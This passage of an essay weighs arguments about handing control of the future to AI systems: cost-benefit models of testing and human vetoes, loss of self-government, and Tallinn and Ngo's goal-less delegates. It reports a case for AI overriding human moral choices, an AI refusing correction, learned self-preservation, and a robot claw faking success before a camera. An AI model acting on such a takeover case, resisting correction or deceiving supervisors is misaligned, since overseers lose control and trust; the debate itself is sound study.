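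Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without moral guidance would achieve less than 10% of that, or less than 1% of the best. If human rule is worth that little, an AI with a 2% chance of achieving the best future is the better choice, even if it otherwise achieves nothing. The first condition, strong evidence of good motives, would then seem far too demanding.

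The conditions make sense if people can wait. Suppose a period of testing raises the chance of success from 2% to 90% but loses 1% of the future's value. Handing over immediately then secures an expected 2% of that value, while testing first secures about 89%. So even someone with a very low opinion of human rule has a strong reason to test first. The reason is stronger if a misaligned AI might create something worse than nothing.

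### Self-government and the power to correct

Handing control to an AI would mean most people no longer govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and that few people object to children having no vote. But voters can remove a representative, and children get the vote when they grow up. Korinek and Balwit's worry about a benevolent dictator also applies.

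Bentham's Bulldog also suspects that voting matters only because it leads to good decisions. If so, it is hard to justify keeping it when it leads to worse ones. Even someone who values self-government for its own sake might accept losing it if that helped billions of digital minds for every human who lost a say. One proposal is to give digital minds political rights, so that they would gradually outnumber human voters and make most decisions. The argument for giving up human self-government depends on digital minds being conscious, and on AI systems caring about them more than people would.

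As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens elsewhere. This resembles the first row of the table on human welfare, where people got nearly everything they wanted from a tiny share of the resources. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that many people would still be horrified if the AI systems filled distant galaxies with vast numbers of barely happy lives.

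Losing the power to correct mistakes is harder to accept. People who keep control can hand it over later, but an AI might never give it back. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have also locked in harmful institutions for long periods, and suggests a legal process for taking back control, similar to a constitutional convention. However, an AI that controls everything would have to choose to obey the law, so the process could fail if the AI were unwilling to accept correction, which is when people would need it most.

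A human veto might offer better protection. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. But Carlsen is known to be trying to win, whereas an AI's goals may differ from ours. Suppose each of an AI's plans has a probability q of being a disaster with a value of −100, and is otherwise worth 1. If people veto half of the disasters and a fifth of the good plans, the veto prevents an average loss of 50q per plan and gives up an average gain of 0.2(1 − q). It is therefore worth having whenever q is above about 0.4%.

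Bentham's Bulldog expects people to veto plans that would correct their worst moral errors. If the good plans they veto are worth 20 each instead of 1, the veto is worth having only when q is above 7.4%. A veto therefore makes sense while trust in the AI is limited, but the case for it weakens as evidence of the AI's good motives grows. A veto may also become impractical if decisions have to be made very quickly.

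### Delegates with no goals of their own

There may be a middle option between people doing everything themselves and handing everything over. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo propose AI systems that make complex decisions when asked but have no lasting goals outside the task. Such a delegate tries to do only what its principal intends, and it understands unspoken limits as a sensible employee would. A delegate asked to divide this year's repair grants wouldn't try to influence next year's election, even to help the city.

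Tallinn and Ngo contrast this with aligning an AI to what people would want if they were wiser. Such an AI might think it understands people better than they understand themselves, and so hide information or disobey. Tallinn and Ngo's delegate would never do something it had been explicitly told not to do, though it might refuse to do something illegal or unethical. Bentham's Bulldog wants a very different AI, one that can act on moral conclusions that people reject.

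Training a delegate means discouraging goals that are useful in every task, such as survival. Tallinn and Ngo imagine an AI that follows instructions in a virtual world full of traps. Because it can't complete most tasks after falling into a trap, it may learn to value survival for its own sake. Developers could counter this by sometimes telling it to walk into a trap and rewarding it for obeying. Users could also mark down any action that went beyond their request, even if it was helpful.

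The method depends on people noticing bad behaviour, which gets harder as systems become more capable. In one experiment, an AI that was supposed to grasp a ball with a robotic claw learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to succeed. Tallinn and Ngo suggest using other AI systems to help with supervision, for example by having two of them argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, but they describe these methods as speculative. Competition may also push developers towards systems that don't wait for human approval, as has already happened to some extent in high-speed financial trading.

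A delegate also won't stop its principal from making bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo consider this an advantage, because it keeps a clear boundary between delegates and fully independent systems. But it leaves human moral errors in place, which Bentham's Bulldog would object to, and it gives great power to whoever instructs the delegates. If one person could direct most of the world's AI systems, the utilitarian and the Christian would have good reason to fear each other. Delegates therefore need political limits on who may instruct them and for what purpose.

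Delegating only some problems also avoids the need for near-perfect alignment, which Herrmann and colleagues' theorem requires only for delegating *every* problem. An AI doesn't have to meet that standard if a government lets it allocate grants and hospital beds but keeps decisions about constitutions and other star systems for itself.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could find out whether training tends to omit values or only distorts their weights, and whether AI systems become stricter maximisers as they grow more capable. Experience will show whether people follow good moral advice from AI systems or, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, ignore it. Whether people would agree after long reflection is also partly a factual question, but someone first has to decide what counts as good reflection.

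The claim that an AI could be better than people at ethics is harder to classify. If there are objective moral truths, an AI might be better at finding them, though people would still need a way to check its answers. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that if there are none, AI systems should seek a reasonable compromise between human values. Somebody would then have to make a value judgment about which compromises are reasonable.

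Other disagreements would remain even if everyone could foresee exactly what an AI would do. Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky could disagree about whether a future that repeats the same blissful moment forever is a catastrophe. People also differ on whether self-government is worth having when someone else would govern better. If everyone knew that an AI would leave humanity a tiny part of the universe to enjoy in peace and use the rest for paperclips, many people might be content, but Yudkowsky and Soares would call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale.
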